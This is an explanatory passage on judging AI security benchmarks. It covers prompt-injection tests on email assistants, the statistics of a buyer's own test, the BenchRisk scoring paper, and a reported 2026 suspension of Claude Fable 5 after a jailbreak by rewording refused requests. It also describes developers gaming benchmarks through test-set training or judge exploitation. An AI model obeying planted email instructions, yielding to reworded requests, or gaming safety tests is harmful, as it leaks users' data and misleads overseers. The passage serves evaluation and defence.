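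Anthropic's published list of what the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 cover doesn't include prompt injection, and it explicitly excludes fraud that involves no malware. The list does include moving stolen data off its owner's devices, but an assistant that emails a statement to the wrong person looks as if it is doing its job. Some developers may be good at defending against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, as Anthropic's results in several tests suggest. The broker can't assume this, though, because Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did very well against Cisco's multi-turn jailbreaks but worse than three Claude models against prompt injection.

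The broker then finds a table that does fit. A company that sells email filters sent each model 100 emails with planted instructions, which succeeded 5% of the time against Alder and 10% against Birch. Companies that sell protection gain from high attack success rates for every model, so the broker can mostly trust the ranking and suspect that both rates are too high, unless Alder's developer paid for the test.

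The seller ran its tests in May. If Alder's developer has since replaced the version it tested, the 5% describes a product the broker can't buy and is at most a hint about its successor. The broker should also check that both assistants in the test could look up records and send email, because an assistant without email access can't leak anything that way.

An unequal number of tries would invalidate the comparison. If the seller gave the attacker one try per email against Alder and three against Birch, a success rate of only 3.5% per try would produce Birch's 10%. Birch would then be more secure than Alder, whose rate per try is 5%. If the attacker got one try per email against each, the comparison is fair, but the rates understate the danger from a persistent fraudster. With ten independent tries, even Alder's 5% becomes 40%. The best judge here is a program that checks whether customer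 data reached the attacker's address. A language model that reads only the assistant's final reply would miss an assistant that sends the data without mentioning it.

Suppose the seller's figures are averages over two equal sets of attacks, one planted in emails and one in web pages. Alder's 5% could then be 9% on emails and 1% on web pages, and Birch's 10% could be 2% and 18%. The broker's assistant doesn't browse the web, so the broker should prefer Birch. If the seller's test used only email attacks, Alder keeps its lead.

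That five-point lead may still be luck, because with 100 emails per model it has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The broker also needs to know how each model handles honest emails, which often contain legitimate instructions such as a request to change an address.

A second publisher helps most if it wrote its own attacks and has a different stake in the result, as a government institute would. Suppose each publisher puts the models in the right order 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the broker starts with no opinion and both publishers put Alder first, the broker can be about 94% confident that Alder belongs first. A second publisher that reused the first one's emails would add much less.

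### How large the firm's own test should be

If the published evidence leaves Alder and Birch close, the broker can run its own test with its own system prompt, its own tools and invented customer records. Suppose it sends each model 300 emails with planted instructions, and 15 succeed against Alder (5%) and 30 against Birch (10%). The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two rates would typically vary by chance, is

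√(0.05 × 0.95/300 + 0.10 × 0.90/300) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

The five-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, above the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the broker can be reasonably confident that Alder resists these attacks better.

The test could easily have missed the difference between the models. If the true rates are 5% and 10%, a test of this size will find a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors only about 65% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 430 emails per model, and telling 5% from 7% with the same reliability takes about 2,200. A firm that can't run that many should treat models this close as tied and choose on price or usefulness.

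The calculation also assumes 300 independent trials. If the broker writes 30 emails and rewords each ten times, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between results for versions of the same email means the 300 trials give only as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the gap shrinks to 1.7 standard errors. The broker should therefore write more distinct emails and fewer variations of each. It should also add a few hundred legitimate emails to measure over-refusal, and decide before the test how much usefulness it would give up for security.

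One attack in 20 succeeds even against the top-scoring model, so whichever model the broker buys, it would be wise to have a person approve any change to a customer's bank details.

### BenchRisk

Few buyers have time to audit every benchmark themselves. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, which is meant to do some of that work for them. It scores benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading their users. The team read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could give a user faulty information for a decision, and 196 mitigations, which make a failure less likely or less harmful.

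BenchRisk gives each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, as if it were certain to happen. Risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk it removes. For example, a developer that can run a benchmark as often as it likes can keep adjusting its model until the score looks good. This failure has a severity of 0.8. A benchmark that restricts testing on demand cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. The points add up to a score from 0 to 100 in each of five areas: longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility.

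All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses in at least one area. They scored worst on longevity, which is how long a benchmark stays useful once developers know about it. Only two scored above 28 on longevity, because most benchmarks come from academics who publish their data so that others can repeat the work. Sixteen had no safeguard against defining a task too broadly for the test to cover. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, had the highest average score, 74.

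The list includes none of the vendors' security leaderboards, but it includes two of the five tests in HELM Safety, BBQ and Anthropic Red Team. BBQ averaged 49 and scored 0 for longevity, while Anthropic Red Team averaged 30 and scored 5 for longevity. BBQ's 81 for consistency can't make up for its longevity score if developers have trained on its questions. BenchRisk prints each benchmark's lowest score beside its average, and a buyer should look at the lowest score first.

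BenchRisk's scores are less precise than they look, because McGregor and colleagues estimated the severities and likelihoods themselves. When five members of the team scored BBQ separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, with a kappa of 0.53, which counts as moderate agreement. The team also compared its scores with those from BetterBench, an earlier rating scheme, and found no significant relationship. They argue that the two schemes measure different things, which is plausible, since BetterBench rewards open data and BenchRisk often penalises it, but a buyer who consulted both might get opposite advice.

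BenchRisk has conflicts of interest too. At least one team member helped create AILuminate, which ranked first, and at least one helped create BBQ. The paper marks these cases. In future, the team expects benchmark creators to score their own benchmarks and won't ask them for proof. It reasons that a creator's direct statement is as good as a claim in the creator's own paper, but a buyer has little reason to trust either without a check. BenchRisk's list of failure modes is therefore more useful than its ranking. A buyer can check a leaderboard against the list and ask the publisher about any failure modes it hasn't addressed.

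### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

All this assumes that somebody has compared the models, but in June 2026 the US government acted on a finding about a single model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released it on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 would identify software flaws if they reworded a request it had refused to look like routine maintenance. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in one case the model also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

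Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other developers' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

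The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. That evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to them without the department's permission. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A broker that had built its email assistant on Fable 5 would have lost the assistant overnight for a reason unrelated to email, so buyers have a reason to test a second model in advance.

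Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells its own Nova models, and TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* puts its investment in OpenAI at about $2 billion more than that. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found it unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that the dispute had anything to do with the order.

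Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could do the same things. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) made this claim on the day of the order, naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one example. By 30 June Anthropic was reporting that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the one exploit. If that is right, the suspension took little away from attackers, who could have used another model.

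Anthropic had a great deal to lose, and it doesn't say how many tries each model needed. Outside experts did support Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that about 100 security professionals signed a letter saying that several other models could review code in a similar way. These are informed opinions, but they would be more convincing if someone outside Anthropic had rerun Amazon's prompts on the other models and published the results.

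The administration disagreed. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell short of Mythos.

This last argument is stronger than Anthropic's reply. Fable 5's safeguards hold back abilities that weaker models don't have, so an official could reasonably take a small breach as a sign that a larger one was possible. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that by Anthropic's account the British AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents within days. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

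A comparison could have tested both positions. Officials could have tried Amazon's technique on other models to see whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. They could then have tried it on harder tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do, to see how far the breach went. They don't appear to have done either before issuing the order. CNAS recommends that the government set up a permanent process to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other models and judge its severity before choosing a response.

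Anthropic has drafted a similar severity scale, which gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that offers attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. Amazon's finding would presumably score at or near the bottom, so Anthropic has an interest in that rule. The rule is still sensible, and CNAS, which sells no models, also wants to know whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

The end of the suspension doesn't settle who was right. Anthropic had by then added a new filter, and *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the company had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic says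 that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI agrees with that summary, the original order is harder to justify.

### What a developer should do with a bad result

A developer should first try to reproduce the finding with the same model version, settings and number of tries. If it can't, it should ask the publisher for the records before disputing the result publicly, since either side may have set the model up wrongly. It should also run the attacks on its competitors' models, as Anthropic did, because a weakness shared by every model calls for a different response from one found only in its own.

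The developer then has to fix the weakness behind the attacks, which is harder than blocking them. Anthropic says its new filter stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the filter handles a different technique with the same aim. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Moussouris had warned that any attempt at a fix would make the model less useful to defenders. So a developer should measure how often the model or its filter refuses harmless requests before and after the change, and publish both figures.

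A developer can tell a real fix from one that only blocks known attacks by testing it on attacks that weren't used to design it. Suppose Alder's developer receives 200 successful attacks, ten from each of 20 templates. It can use ten templates to design the fix and save the other ten to test it. If the success rate falls to 2% on the attacks used for the design but only to 60% on the saved ones, the developer has mostly taught Alder to recognise the examples. The developer should split the attacks by template, because otherwise rewordings of the same template could end up in both groups.

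The benchmark itself needs the same scrutiny, because a developer could cheat by training on the test prompts, picking whichever version scores best, or exploiting the judge. McGregor and colleagues explain that if AILuminate's judge were public, a developer could run it inside its own product, filter out every reply it marked unsafe, and get a perfect safety score. Customers would then get a product that repeats all of the judge's mistakes.

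When a developer disagrees with a result, it should answer with data. Google replied to FAR.AI that jailbreaks differ in severity, which was fair but gave readers nothing to check. Anthropic's reply on 30 June was better because it named the models it had tested. It would have been more useful if it had also given the number of tries, the success rate for each model and enough detail for CAISI or another qualified tester to repeat the work.

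A developer with a good result also has a duty of care, because its marketing will reach people who never see the table. OpenAI could fairly say that in July 2026 FAR.AI tried 1,500 static attacks on four closed models and found no universal jailbreak for weapons or cyber misuse in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. First place in a ranking doesn't justify calling a model "the world's most secure AI model". The date matters because the Fable 5 that returned on 1 July had a filter that the 9 June version lacked, so a score for one version doesn't apply to the other.
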